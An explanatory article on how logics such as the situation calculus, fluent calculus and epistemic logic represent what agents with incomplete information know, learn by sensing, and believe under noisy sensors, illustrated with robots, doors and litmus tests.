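# Knowledge, Action and Sensing in Agents with Incomplete Information

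## What is the difference between the state of the world and what an agent knows of it?

In artificial intelligence, and in the logic and philosophy it draws on, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a program or a person. Most agents act on incomplete information. A delivery robot does not know which office doors are shut, and a doctor does not know which infection a patient has. Such an agent must distinguish how the world is from how it might be, given what the agent knows. A fully informed agent could treat these as the same. Some actions change the world, some change what the agent knows, and many change both. Since the 1960s, logicians and computer scientists have tried to describe these changes exactly and to find plans that work despite the agent's incomplete information.

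A robot wants the door in front of it to be open, but does not know whether it is open or closed. A button beside the door toggles it, so pressing the button opens a closed door and closes an open one. Thielscher's *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot* uses a door of this kind to separate what a robot could physically do from what it knows enough to do.

### States, fluents and actions

A fluent is a property of the world whose truth or value can change when an agent acts. The robot's position and whether a door is closed are fluents, but which room lies behind the door is not, because none of the robot's actions can change it. A state assigns a value to every fluent. If there are n fluents, each either true or false, there are 2ⁿ states, so one door that can be open or closed has two states and ten such doors have 1,024.

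McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, used fluents to describe the world to a program that was to decide what to do by proving, in formal logic, that a strategy would reach its goal. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write down a complete state, so their program would hold only some facts about a situation and deduce others from them. Later work on their formalism, the situation calculus, uses the word in a different sense, which has become the standard one. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, treat a situation as a history, the sequence of actions done since some starting point. If each press of a button opens or closes a door, then after a robot presses it twice the door is back in its original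 state, but the robot is in a new situation in this later sense because its history now includes two presses.

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person can get into conversation with someone by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed because their premises did not rule out that the caller's telephone vanished, or that the other person left home, while the caller was looking up the number. They had to add by hand that these things stay as they were. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect of every action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. Its only premises are that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, these premises imply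 that it is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the move might have changed its colour. Adding that moving leaves colour unchanged fixes this, but a domain with 50 actions and 200 fluents would need close to 10,000 such statements, since most actions leave most things unchanged. Compact solutions came later, and the encyclopedia considers the technical problem more or less solved.

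The actions discussed so far are ordinary actions, such as pressing the button, which an agent does to change the world. An agent does a sensing action to change what it knows. A sensing action is pure if it leaves the rest of the world unchanged, as looking at the door does. Many real actions are mixed. For example, dipping litmus paper into a solution changes the paper and also gives the person holding it information about the solution. Formal work usually keeps the two kinds separate for convenience, and a mixed action can often be split into an ordinary action followed by a sensing action.

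### Knowledge as truth in every possible state

Reasoning about what an agent learns by looking requires a definition of knowledge. The standard one goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, which describes what agents know in terms of what they cannot rule out. An agent knows something if it is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. "World" here can simply mean "state".

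The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) works through the case of Zoe, who cannot see her yard but can hear it. There may or may not be a hen in it, and there may or may not be a dog, which makes four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, so she can exclude both worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the remaining two apart. A hen is present in both, so she knows there is a hen. A dog is present in only one, so she does not know whether there is a dog. Logicians record all this in an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds that the agent cannot rule out when in it. Written R, it gives the definition its usual form:

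The agent knows φ in world w if and only if φ is true in every world w′ such that w R w′.

Different assumptions about R yield different properties of knowledge, and authors in this field usually want three.

The least controversial property is that whatever the agent knows is true. This holds exactly when every world is accessible from itself, so that the agent never rules out the actual world. Positive introspection means that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. This requires R to be transitive (if w₂ is accessible from w₁ and w₃ from w₂, then w₃ is accessible from w₁). Negative introspection means that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not. If all three properties hold, R is an equivalence relation, which divides the worlds into separate groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart.

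Hintikka accepted the first two and rejected the third, negative introspection. There is good reason to hesitate over it, because people can be wrong about what they know. Someone may believe she knows that a door is open when it is closed. She does not know that it is open, since it isn't. By negative introspection she knows that she does not know it, and if knowing something involves believing it, she also believes that she does not know it. So either her beliefs contradict each other or the case cannot arise, and it plainly can arise for people. Negative introspection therefore suits an agent that may be ignorant but is never mistaken. Computer scientists have mostly accepted that restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, who wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, use all three properties, as do many others.

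Another idealisation comes from the definition of knowledge itself, not from any assumption about R. If φ is true in every accessible world and ψ follows logically from φ, then ψ is true in all those worlds too. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the proof, which is true of no real agent. This hardly matters when the agent is reasoning about a door and a button, but it would be absurd to assume it of an agent reasoning about arithmetic.

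When R is an equivalence relation, a single agent's knowledge is determined by the equivalence class that contains the actual state. This set of states is the agent's knowledge state, which many planning papers call a belief state. "The agent knows φ" is either true at every member of the set or false at every member, so introspection needs no separate machinery. Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, accordingly describe a moment by a pair ⟨s, Σ⟩, where s is the real state of the world and Σ is the set of states the agent thinks it may be in. The assumption that knowledge is true becomes the condition that s belongs to Σ.

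Hintikka's logic did not include actions, while McCarthy and Hayes represented actions but had only a makeshift account of knowledge. They saw that a person must have the key to open a safe with a key, but must know the combination to open a combination safe. To represent a person's idea of the combination, they introduced a special function, which they called ad hoc. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1977) combined a possible-worlds logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. Moore later explained in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (1985) that both are needed because an agent without complete knowledge must also ask whether it knows enough to carry out its plan, and how it could find out the rest.

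### What the robot can do about the door

The robot starts with the knowledge state {open, closed}. Son and Baral give two general rules for how actions change such a set. An ordinary action replaces each state in the set with the state that would result from performing the action there. A pure sensing action removes the states that disagree with the actual world on the sensed fluent.

A press opens a closed door and closes an open one, so the set of possible states after a press is still {closed, open}. More presses don't help, because an even number leaves the door as it was and an odd number reverses it. Either way, one of the two starting states ends with a closed door. Thielscher proves the corresponding result by induction for a robot called Blindie, which can press but cannot see. In Thielscher's version the door is in fact open, so nothing in the state of the world prevents Blindie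 from walking through it. But a robot there may enter a room only if it knows of an open door, and Blindie will never know that the door is open, however often it presses.

When the robot looks at the door, {open, closed} shrinks to {closed} if the door is closed and to {open} if it is open. The result depends on the actual state, which is why Son and Baral need both parts of their pair. Before looking, the robot cannot predict which set it will end up with, but it can predict that it will have one of the two and so will know whether to press. If the robot can also force the door, doing so leaves it open whatever its earlier state. Both members of {open, closed} then become "open", and the robot knows the door is open without having learned whether it was open before.

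| Plan | If the door starts open | If the door starts closed | Does the robot know at the end that the door is open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press once | closed | open | no |
| Press twice | open | closed | no |
| Force the door | open | open | yes |
| Look, then press if closed | open | open | yes |

Forcing the door is a conformant plan, a fixed sequence of actions (here just one) that reaches the goal from every possible initial state without sensing. Looking and then pressing if the door is closed is a contingent plan, which branches on what the agent observes. Both plans reach the goal, so the robot can avoid sensing by taking a stronger action.

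Son and Baral describe a high-security door that jams permanently if anyone pushes it while it is locked. An agent that does not know whether the door is locked can push it, check the lock, or flip the lock, which locks an unlocked door and unlocks a locked one. Pushing immediately fails if the door is locked, and flipping the lock before pushing fails if the door was unlocked. More flips don't help, because any number of them has the same effect as one or none. No fixed sequence of flips and pushes therefore works in both cases, and the agent cannot recover from a wrong push, so it has to check the lock first. Without checking, it cannot follow the rule "push if unlocked, otherwise flip and push", because it does not know which half of the rule applies.

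All of this assumes that the agent knows how its actions work. Thielscher drops that assumption for a second robot, which knows that the door is closed but not that a press always reverses the door's state. After a press, this robot cannot tell whether the door has changed, and it will never know that the door is open, however many times it presses.

### A set or a distribution

A knowledge state only divides states of the world into possible and impossible, which is enough for some purposes. Suppose a robot knows that at least one of two doors is open but not which, a case that Thielscher also treats. Its knowledge state has three members: both open, only the first open, and only the second open. If the robot looks at the first door and finds it closed, only the third state remains possible, so it knows that the second door is open without having looked at it. This conclusion is certain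 and requires no probabilities.

Sets can take a lot of computation to handle, however. Ten fluents give 1,024 states but 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states, a number with 309 digits. Son and Baral therefore study approximations in which each fluent is true, false or unknown. These have at most 3ⁿ states for n fluents, or 59,049 for ten. They cannot represent "at least one of the two doors is open", so the agent can no longer make the inference about the second door.

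A set of possibilities cannot express that one is more likely than another. A robot that is 99 per cent sure the door is closed and a robot with no opinion have the same knowledge state, {open, closed}. A set also cannot record evidence that gradually makes one possibility more likely. Bacchus and colleagues imagine a sensor whose error is never more than 2 units, and a run of readings that all fall between 2.8 and 3.1. The agent can conclude that the true value lies between 1.1 and 4.8. More readings like these will not narrow that range, although a sensible observer would grow more confident that the value is close to 3.

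A belief distribution meets this need by giving each possible state a probability. Bacchus and colleagues assign a non-negative weight to every situation the agent considers possible and define its degree of belief in φ as a ratio:

Bel(φ) = (total weight of the possible situations where φ is true) / (total weight of all possible situations)

If there are finitely many states and every possible one has a positive probability, the agent's knowledge state can be recovered from the probability distribution as the set of states with probability above zero. On a continuous scale, that set can leave out possible states, because an exact position can have probability zero and still be possible.

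McCarthy and Hayes agreed that their formalism would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed attaching a probability to every sentence, partly because the information needed to assign the numbers is not ordinarily available. A single probability distribution also blurs the distinction people make between known chance and ignorance. A robot that saw someone toss a fair coin to decide whether to leave a door open or closed should give "open" a probability of one half. A robot that knows nothing about the door may assign the same probability for want of a better one, and nobody could tell from the number alone which robot had seen the coin toss.

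An agent's choice of action can depend on whether it represents what it knows as a set of possible states or as a probability distribution over them. Suppose looking and pressing each take 1 unit of effort and forcing the door takes 1.5. If the robot has only the set {open, closed}, it can compare worst cases. Looking and then pressing may take 2 units, so it should force the door. If it has a distribution, it can compare averages. Let p be the probability that the door is closed. Looking, then pressing only if the door is closed, takes 1 + p units on average. At p = 0.9 that is 1.9, so forcing the door still takes less effort, but at p = 0.1 it is 1.1, so the robot does better to look first.

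## How does a logic describe what an agent learns by acting and by sensing?

For one door, it is easy to list the possible states and update the list by hand. A robot in a large building needs general rules that let it prove, even from a very incomplete description of the building, what will be true and what it will know after any sequence of actions. The situation calculus, in the form Raymond Reiter gave it in the early 1990s, is one of the most widely used languages for writing such rules. Most work on knowledge and sensing either builds on it or uses it as a point of comparison.

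### Describing what actions change

In Reiter's version, the constant S₀ stands for the initial situation, before any action, and do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A robot that looks at a door and then presses its button ends up in do(press, do(look, S₀)), where the innermost action comes first. A fluent takes a situation as its last argument, so Closed(s) means the door is closed in s.

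A designer first specifies the preconditions of each action. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, it is next to the object and the object is not heavy. The designer then writes effect axioms, which describe what each action changes. Bacchus and colleagues list three for the fluent Broken: dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb exploding next to an object breaks it, and repairing an object makes it no longer broken.

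These axioms do not settle whether a broken vase is still broken after the robot opens a window. That is the frame problem, and Reiter solved it by assuming that the list of effects is complete, so that no action can break or mend anything in a way the designer has left out. An object can then be broken after an action for only two reasons: the action broke it, or it was broken already and the action did not repair it. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ≡ for "if and only if", this becomes, for any action a that is possible in s:

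Broken(x, do(a, s)) ≡ (a drops x ∧ Fragile(x, s)) ∨ (a explodes a bomb that is next to x in s) ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬(a repairs x))

This is a successor-state axiom, a formula giving exactly when a fluent holds after an action in terms of what held before it. All such axioms for true-or-false fluents have the same shape:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which a makes F true, and γ⁻ for the conditions under which a makes F false. Reiter showed how to derive the axiom automatically from the effect axioms and the completeness assumption.

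Opening a window is not a drop, an explosion or a repair, so for that action the axiom for Broken reduces to "broken afterwards if and only if broken before". The proof also needs the premise that "open the window" is not another name for "repair the vase", so the full theory includes axioms stating that different action names refer to different actions. The domain with 50 actions and 200 fluents now needs 200 successor-state axioms and 50 preconditions, instead of close to 10,000 statements about what stays the same.

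For the door, where pressing the button reverses the door's state and forcing it always leaves it open, the axiom is:

Closed(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = press ∧ ¬Closed(s)) ∨ (Closed(s) ∧ a ≠ press ∧ a ≠ force)

The completeness assumption can fail when fluents constrain one another. If no lamp can be lit while the main switch is off, then turning off the switch puts out every lamp, although no effect axiom for the lamps mentions the switch. Bacchus and colleagues therefore assume there are no such constraints. They note that an extension of Reiter's method can build the indirect effects of some constraints into the successor-state axioms.

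### Situations the agent cannot rule out

For some purposes, a robot's logic doesn't need to mention knowledge explicitly. The robot knows whatever follows from its axioms, and when it looks at a door, it adds the result to them. But as *Cognitive Robotics* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2007) points out, the robot also has to reason about what it does not know, for instance when it decides whether to look. For that it needs formulas about its own knowledge.

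Moore supplied them by using situations as the possible worlds of Hintikka's logic. K(s′, s) means that s′ is accessible from s, so that an agent in s might, for all it knows, be in s′. (The order of the two arguments is the reverse of that in the accessibility relation R.) The definition of knowledge carries over directly:

Knows(φ, s) if and only if φ holds in every s′ such that K(s′, s).

Representing an agent that starts out ignorant requires more than one initial situation. S₀ represents how things really are, and the others represent ways things might have been. Each is the root of its own tree of possible futures.

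Actions change which situations are accessible, so Moore treated K as a fluent too. This raises a frame problem for knowledge, because we must specify what an agent still knows, and still doesn't know, after it acts. Moore gave one rule for ordinary actions and another for sensing actions. *The Frame Problem And Knowledge-Producing Actions* (Scherl and Levesque, 1993) combined Moore's ideas with Reiter's and gave K its own successor-state axiom. Scherl and Levesque returned to this solution in *Knowledge, action, and the frame problem* (2003).

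Levesque and Lakemeyer write the axiom with a predicate SF, for "sensed fluent". SF(a, s) is true if doing a in s would give a positive sensor reading. For looking at the door, SF(look, s) ≡ Closed(s). An ordinary action gives no information, so the designer can make SF true for it in every situation. The axiom is:

K(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ there is some s′ such that K(s′, s) ∧ (SF(a, s′) ≡ SF(a, s)) ∧ s″ = do(a, s′)

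When an agent does action a in situation s, it rules out every situation it had considered possible in which a would have given a different reading from the one a gives in s. The situations it then considers possible are those that result from doing a in each of the rest.

*On the Role of Possibility in Action Execution and Knowledge* (Vaezian, 2019) presents a version in which a sensing action returns a value instead of a yes or no, so reading a thermometer eliminates every situation with a different temperature. *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories* (Petrick and Levesque, 2002) also allows actions that always reveal whether G is true, but reveal whether F is true only if G is. For example, a robot that looks at a door may learn whether the door is open, and learn whether the light inside is on only if the door is open.

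Suppose the door is closed in S₀ and open in S₁, and the robot in S₀ cannot tell whether it is in S₀ or S₁. The axiom then gives the following.

| What the robot does in S₀ | Situations it then considers possible | The door in those situations |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | S₀ and S₁ | closed in S₀, open in S₁ |
| press | do(press, S₀) and do(press, S₁) | open in the one from S₀, closed in the one from S₁ |
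| look | do(look, S₀) | closed |
| look, then press | do(press, do(look, S₀)) | open |
| press, then look | do(look, do(press, S₀)) | open |

A robot that presses and then looks knows that the door is open now. It also knows that the door was initially closed, because the only history it still considers possible starts in S₀. A knowledge state made up of plain states would not record this, because a plain state does not include the history that led to it.

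### What an agent keeps and what it gains

Scherl and Levesque proved that pure sensing changes only what the agent knows, and that ordinary actions change its knowledge only as their effects require. The axiom also implies, without a separate rule for memory, that an agent continues to know what it knows unless something relevant changes. Suppose a robot knows that a lamp is on and presses the door button. The lamp was on in every situation the robot considered possible, and pressing the button does not affect lamps, so the lamp is still on in every situation it considers possible afterwards. By the same reasoning, a robot that did not know whether the lamp was on still does not know after pressing the button.

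Thielscher proved a theorem of this kind in a different formalism. It covers actions that the agent knows to be possible and whose effects it knows accurately. If such an action does not affect a fluent, the agent knows afterwards that the fluent holds if and only if it knew so before. The agent must already know that the action is possible because otherwise it could learn something from the action's success. For example, if a robot can lift only objects that are not heavy and is unsure whether a box is heavy, it learns that the box is not heavy by picking it up.

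Scherl and Levesque also proved that a designer needs to impose conditions such as reflexivity and transitivity on K only in the initial situations, because K then satisfies them in every later situation. For reflexivity, suppose s is accessible from itself. Then do(a, s) is also accessible from itself, because it results from doing a in a situation, s, that is accessible from s and gives the same sensor reading. An agent that has perfect sensors and starts with no false beliefs therefore never acquires any.

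### Learning what no sensor detects

A chemist cannot see whether a solution is acid, but can test it with litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in an alkaline solution. Moore argued that what the chemist learns should follow from general principles about knowledge and action, because the chemist sees the colour and infers the acidity from it. Simply listing knowledge of whether the solution is acid as an effect of the test would hide this reasoning.

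In the situation calculus it does, if one splits the test into an ordinary action, dip, and a pure sensing action, look. Neither changes the acidity of the solution, so Acid(do(a, s)) ≡ Acid(s). The colour of the paper depends on the last dip:

Red(do(a, s)) ≡ (a = dip ∧ Acid(s)) ∨ (Red(s) ∧ a ≠ dip)

Looking reveals only the paper's colour, so SF(look, s) ≡ Red(s). Suppose the paper starts out blue and the chemist considers two situations possible, S₀ with an acid solution and S₁ with an alkaline one. Looking at the paper before dipping it would not distinguish them, because it is blue in both. Dipping the paper leaves both possibilities open, but the paper is now red in do(dip, S₀) and blue in do(dip, S₁), so the chemist knows that it is red if and only if the solution is acid. Looking then eliminates one possibility. If the paper is red, only do(look, do(dip, S₀)) remains, so the chemist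 knows that the solution is acid, even though no axiom refers to knowledge of acidity.

Moore also described people for whom the test would fail. Someone who walks in and sees red paper on the table learns its colour but nothing about the solution, because the paper may have been red all along. Another person might watch the paper go in and change colour but not know how litmus works. To learn from the test, the chemist must therefore see the colour, know that the paper was dipped, and know how the colour depends on the acidity.

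An agent can sometimes learn a hidden fact by sensing alone. Forth and Shanahan, in *Indirect and Conditional Sensing in the Event Calculus*, consider a device with two inputs that an agent can observe and an output that it cannot. The output is on only if both inputs are on. The agent senses one input first. If that input is off, the agent knows that the output is off and need not sense the other input. If it is on, the agent senses the other input too. Forth and Shanahan prove that this plan always ends with the agent knowing the state of the output. Their proof is in the event calculus, a logic in which events happen at points in time and make fluents start or stop holding.

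### When the agent does not know what its actions do

Scherl and Levesque's axiom cannot easily represent a person who has never heard of litmus, because the same successor-state axioms govern the real situation and every situation the agent considers possible. The agent therefore knows the effects of all its actions.

Thielscher's fluent calculus keeps the two apart. In this formalism a state is an object in its own right, composed of the fluents that are true in it, and KState(s, z) means that in situation s the robot considers state z possible. Every action has a state update axiom for its effect on the world and a separate knowledge update axiom for its effect on what the robot considers possible. When the door is closed, the state update for pressing the button is:

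State(do(press, s)) ∘ Closed = State(s)

The symbol ∘ joins fluents into a state, so the old state is the new one with Closed added. The rest of the state stays the same. Reiter's solution reduces the number of axioms to write, but a reasoner that updates its whole description must still apply one axiom to each fluent. Thielscher's equation also removes the need for these separate updates.

Pressing the button always changes the real door, whether or not the robot knows what the button does. If the robot knows, its knowledge update axiom makes the same change to every state it considers possible. If it doesn't, the designer can write a weaker axiom, under which each of those states leads to one where the door has changed and one where it hasn't.

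Some of this is possible in the situation calculus too. The designer can add a fluent, Wired, make the button work only when Wired is true, and not tell the robot whether it is. A robot that knows the door is closed can then press the button, look, and find out whether the button works, by the same reasoning as in the litmus test. With a fixed knowledge update axiom of the weaker kind, the robot could watch the door change many times and still not know what the next press would do. Adding a fluent, however, requires the designer to foresee what the robot might be unsure of.

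### Answering questions about later situations

A planner has to work out what an agent would know after actions it has not yet done. Regression rewrites a question about the future as an equivalent question about the initial situation. Vaezian describes the procedure as repeatedly replacing each fluent that appears after an action with the right-hand side of its successor-state axiom, until only the initial situation is left. The answer does not change because each replacement is equivalent to what it replaces.

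Scherl and Levesque extended this to knowledge, using the axiom for K. If a is an ordinary action, the agent knows φ after a if and only if it already knows that φ would hold after a. For looking at the door, with → for "implies" and φ a fact about the world, Knows(φ, do(look, s)) becomes:

(Closed(s) → Knows(Closed → φ, s)) ∧ (¬Closed(s) → Knows(¬Closed → φ, s))

Suppose someone wants to know whether the robot will know that the door is open after it looks and then presses:

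Knows(¬Closed, do(press, do(look, S₀)))

Pressing leaves the door open if and only if it was closed, so this becomes Knows(Closed, do(look, S₀)). Applying the rule for looking then gives:

(Closed(S₀) → Knows(Closed → Closed, S₀)) ∧ (¬Closed(S₀) → Knows(¬Closed → Closed, S₀))

The left half is always true, since the robot knows that a closed door is closed. In the right half, "¬Closed → Closed" is equivalent to "Closed", and the robot cannot know that the door is closed when it is open. The right half is therefore true only if the door is closed, so the question reduces to Closed(S₀). This means the robot will know that the door is open exactly if the door was closed at the start. If the robot did not look, the question would reduce to Knows(Closed, S₀), so after pressing alone it would know that the door is open only if it already knew that the door was closed.

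Reiter proved that the original question follows from the full theory if and only if the rewritten question follows from the description of the initial situation together with the axioms about action names. Son and Baral also define regression for plans that branch. Regression suits a planner, which compares many possible futures from the same starting point, much better than it suits a robot with a long past. Levesque and Lakemeyer give the example of a robot that has performed millions of actions and must determine whether some condition holds now. It would have to trace the question back through all of those actions.

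Progression replaces the description of the present with an updated one after each action and observation. A robot can do this while its motors are busy, and it can use regression for recent actions that it has not yet processed. However, progression loses information about the past, and it is not always possible. Fangzhen Lin and Reiter found simple theories for which no formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", correctly describes the updated situation.

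One way round this is to assume that the robot starts with complete information, treating anything it cannot show to be true as false. Progression is then an ordinary database update, but the robot is never ignorant of anything. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a compromise, in which the robot evaluates a question only once it has sensed enough to have complete information about it. Yongmei Liu and Levesque instead restricted the theories, and found an efficient form of progression for robots with incomplete information whose actions change only the objects they act on. Pressing a door's button, for example, changes only that door. If an action's effects depend on certain conditions, the robot must also know those conditions.

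Son and Baral built their whole formalism on progression. Their action language consists of short statements in a fixed form, which determine how each action updates the real state and the agent's knowledge state. In their example, a bomb explodes if anyone tries to disarm it while its lock is unlocked. The description includes "disarm causes exploded if ¬locked", "turn causes locked if ¬locked" and "look determines locked". As with their jamming door, an agent that does not know whether the lock is locked must look before doing anything irreversible.

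Readers can follow these statements without knowing any particular logic, as Son and Baral intended. Son and Baral also prove that translating the statements into Scherl and Levesque's formalism yields similar conclusions. They accept that the language is less general than standard logic. For example, it can express that a given fluent is initially true, or that it is initially false, but not that at least one of two doors is initially open.

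### Stating that the agent knows nothing more

Regression often ends with a question about what the agent knows at the start, such as Knows(Closed, S₀). The answer is "no" only if the theory implies that the robot does not know that the door is closed. Leaving the door out of the axioms is not enough. If the only axiom about knowledge is that the robot knows the temperature, then in some models it also knows that the door is closed. A designer would have to list everything the robot does not know, and that list could go on indefinitely.

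In 1990 Levesque introduced a logic with an operator O, for "only knows", alongside the usual K for "knows". Let e be the set of worlds the agent considers possible. Then

Kφ is true if and only if φ is true in every world in e;

Oφ is true if and only if e contains every world in which φ is true and no others.

Kφ allows the agent to know other things besides φ, because e may exclude some worlds in which φ is true, whereas Oφ rules this out. Lakemeyer and Levesque, in *AOL*, give the example of an agent that knows the current temperature. If that is all it knows, it follows that it does not know the barometric pressure. This would not follow with K in place of O. An agent can also draw such conclusions about itself, so if it only knows p, it knows that it does not know an unrelated fact q.

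In AOL, Lakemeyer and Levesque combined this operator with the situation calculus. To give "only" its intended meaning, they had to allow for every possible initial state of the world and every way the world could respond to every sequence of actions. If they had left some out, an agent that knew the initial value of a fluent might automatically have known its later values. In the resulting logic, Scherl and Levesque's solution to the frame problem for knowledge is a theorem.

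A worked example is a robot with a sonar that detects whether a wall is close. At first the robot knows nothing about its surroundings. If it knows that the sonar works, it knows before taking a reading that it will afterwards know whether the wall is close. Suppose the reading shows that the wall is not close. If the robot then moves away from the wall, it still knows that the wall is not close, but if it moves towards the wall, it no longer knows. Proving that it no longer knows requires a complete account of what it knew.

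A later logic of this kind, ES, drops the explicit mention of situations and writes [a]φ for "φ holds after doing a". *Multiagent Only Knowing in Dynamic Systems* (Belle and Lakemeyer, 2014) illustrates it with a fragile object and an action that senses fragility. An agent that knows only how the sensor works does not know that the object is fragile until it uses the sensor. The paper also shows how the logic distinguishes knowing that someone fits a description from knowing who does. For example, an agent that knows only that either A or B has the telephone number 1234 knows that somebody has it, but not who.

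Reasoning about ignorance in this way requires no special methods of proof in ES. Regression turns a question about what the agent will know into one about what it knows initially. The representation theorem then turns that into a series of ordinary first-order questions about what follows from the agent's stated facts. Belle and Lakemeyer prove versions of both results for more than one agent.

AOL relies on second-order logic, which can generalise over properties as well as things but makes proofs harder to automate. According to Thielscher, an advantage of the fluent calculus is that it can be used to reason about what a robot does not know without complex second-order axioms.

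### The ideal agent and the replies

All the possible-worlds accounts describe an agent that knows every consequence of what it knows. Moore conceded that this is not strictly true of anyone and suggested that a more careful theory would treat such inferences as plausible rather than certain. The idealisation also requires a lot of computation. Petrick and Levesque note that with n basic facts, there may be 2ⁿ distinguishable worlds to check before one can conclude that an agent knows something. They study an alternative that takes less computation by tracking knowledge of individual fluents. This approach matters mainly for planning programs.

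Forth and Shanahan avoid possible worlds. They represent knowledge with formulas about formulas, and argue that this solves the problem because a designer can model reasoners of different strength. In the version they present, though, the agent still knows every truth of classical logic, and if it knows P and knows that P implies Q, it also knows Q. It therefore knows every classical consequence of what it knows. Their approach helps instead by no longer requiring the agent to know all the axioms of the theory that describes it, which is especially useful in reasoning about what other agents know.

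Scherl and Levesque's axiom also makes the agent aware of every action. If the real situation is do(press, s), then every situation the agent considers possible also ends with a press. This is reasonable for a robot's own deliberate actions, but much less so when others act out of its sight, which requires a different treatment of knowledge among several agents. A robot also receives some information without choosing to look. For example, many robots run software that constantly estimates their position. Henrik Grosskreutz and Lakemeyer treated each new estimate as an action, performed by something other than the robot, that updates the fluent for the robot's location.

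Another assumption is that the agent succeeds at whatever it does. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a box without knowing that it is too heavy. If the successor-state axiom for holding things includes no check that the action was possible, it implies that the robot is now holding the box. Reiter called the resulting situation, do(pickup, s), a ghost situation and left such situations out of consideration.

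This problem matters more once the logic represents knowledge, because the robot may not know whether the action was possible. In the version of the K axiom that Vaezian treats as standard, the agent keeps only situations in which the action was possible. After the failed attempt, the robot has therefore ruled out the situation it is actually in, and it "knows" that it could lift the box. To fix this, Vaezian reads do(a, s) as the result of attempting a, and revises the successor-state axioms so that they no longer presuppose success. A robot that has tried to lift the box but has not yet checked its gripper should then consider both holding the box and not holding it possible.

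## What if sensors err, actions slip, or the agent is wrong?

So far, sensors have always given the right reading and possible actions have always had exactly the effects in their axioms. But a real robot that tries to move 1 unit may move 0.9, and its distance sensor may show 5 when the wall is 4 units away. Bacchus and colleagues extended Scherl and Levesque's axiom for K to cover both kinds of error. Their theory describes which errors are possible and how likely each one is.

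### Errors the agent cannot see

Reiter's solution to the frame problem requires every action to have exactly one result, so it cannot directly represent a move that sometimes goes wrong. Bacchus and colleagues keep the solution by treating an inexact move as one of many exact moves. In the action advance(x, y), the robot tries to move a distance x and actually moves a distance y. The action's successor-state axiom adds y to the robot's position and ignores x. The robot chooses x but neither chooses nor sees y, so when it tries to move 3 units, it might perform advance(3, 2.8), advance(3, 3.2) or another action of this form without knowing which.

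Scherl and Levesque's axiom would give the robot too much knowledge here, because it makes the agent aware of exactly which action it has done. Bacchus and colleagues therefore add a relation, OI(a, a′, s), which means that the agent in situation s cannot tell whether it has done a or a′. OI stands for "observationally indistinguishable". For moves, the designer writes:

OI(advance(x, y), a′, s) ≡ there is some y′ such that a′ = advance(x, y′)

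An ordinary, reliable action is indistinguishable only from itself. With Poss(a, s) for "a is possible in s", the axiom for K becomes:

K(s″, do(a, s)) ≡ there are some a′ and s′ such that K(s′, s) ∧ OI(a, a′, s) ∧ Poss(a′, s′) ∧ s″ = do(a′, s′)

The situations the agent considers possible after acting are those it could have reached from a situation it considered possible before, by an action that would have seemed the same to it as the one it took.

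Sensing fits the same pattern. The action sense(x, y) is a reading of x when the true position is y. The robot sees x but not y, so it cannot distinguish two readings that show the same number. What makes a reading informative is its precondition. If the sensor's error never exceeds c, then:

Poss(sense(x, y), s) ≡ y = position(s) ∧ |x − y| ≤ c

Suppose the sensor shows 11 and c is 2. In a situation where the robot is at 8, no action of the form sense(11, y) is possible, so the robot rules that situation out.

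Such bounds let us calculate how precisely a robot knows its position. If it knows its position to within a units and then makes a move whose error is at most b, it knows its new position to within a + b. Each further move adds another b. From a reading, it learns its position to within c, and an inaccurate reading never makes its knowledge worse. If a robot knows exactly where it is, it still knows after using a poor sensor, because its position is the same in every situation it considers possible.

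The same reasoning gives the range from 1.1 to 4.8 for the earlier sensor, whose error is at most 2. The highest reading, 3.1, rules out values below 1.1, and the lowest, 2.8, rules out values above 4.8.

### Weighing the possibilities

For the agent to learn more from repeated readings, the theory must describe how likely each error is. Bacchus and colleagues write p(s′, s) for the weight that an agent in s gives to situation s′, and ℓ(a, s) for the likelihood of action a in s. For a move, ℓ is the probability of going y when trying to go x. For a reading, it is the probability that the sensor shows x when the true value is y. The designer supplies these likelihoods for each sensor and motor, and the weights then change by a successor-state axiom of their own:

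p(do(a′, s′), do(a, s)) = p(s′, s) × ℓ(a′, s′) if K(s′, s), OI(a, a′, s) and Poss(a′, s′) all hold, and 0 otherwise.

A situation's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability of what would have had to happen if it were the actual one. The formula for the degree of belief, Bel, stays the same.

In their main example, a robot moves along a line with whole-number positions. It starts with a degree of belief of 1/2 that it is at 10 and 1/8 for each of 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor shows the true position with probability 1/2 and is one unit too high or too low with probability 1/4 each. If the sensor shows 11, the new weight for position 10 is 1/2 × 1/4 = 4/32, for 11 it is 1/8 × 1/2 = 2/32, and for 12 it is 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. Positions 8 and 9 get 0. Dividing by the total, 7/32, gives degrees of belief of 4/7 for 10, 2/7 for 11 and 1/7 for 12. The robot still considers 10 the most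 likely position, although the sensor showed 11, because it was fairly confident of 10 beforehand.

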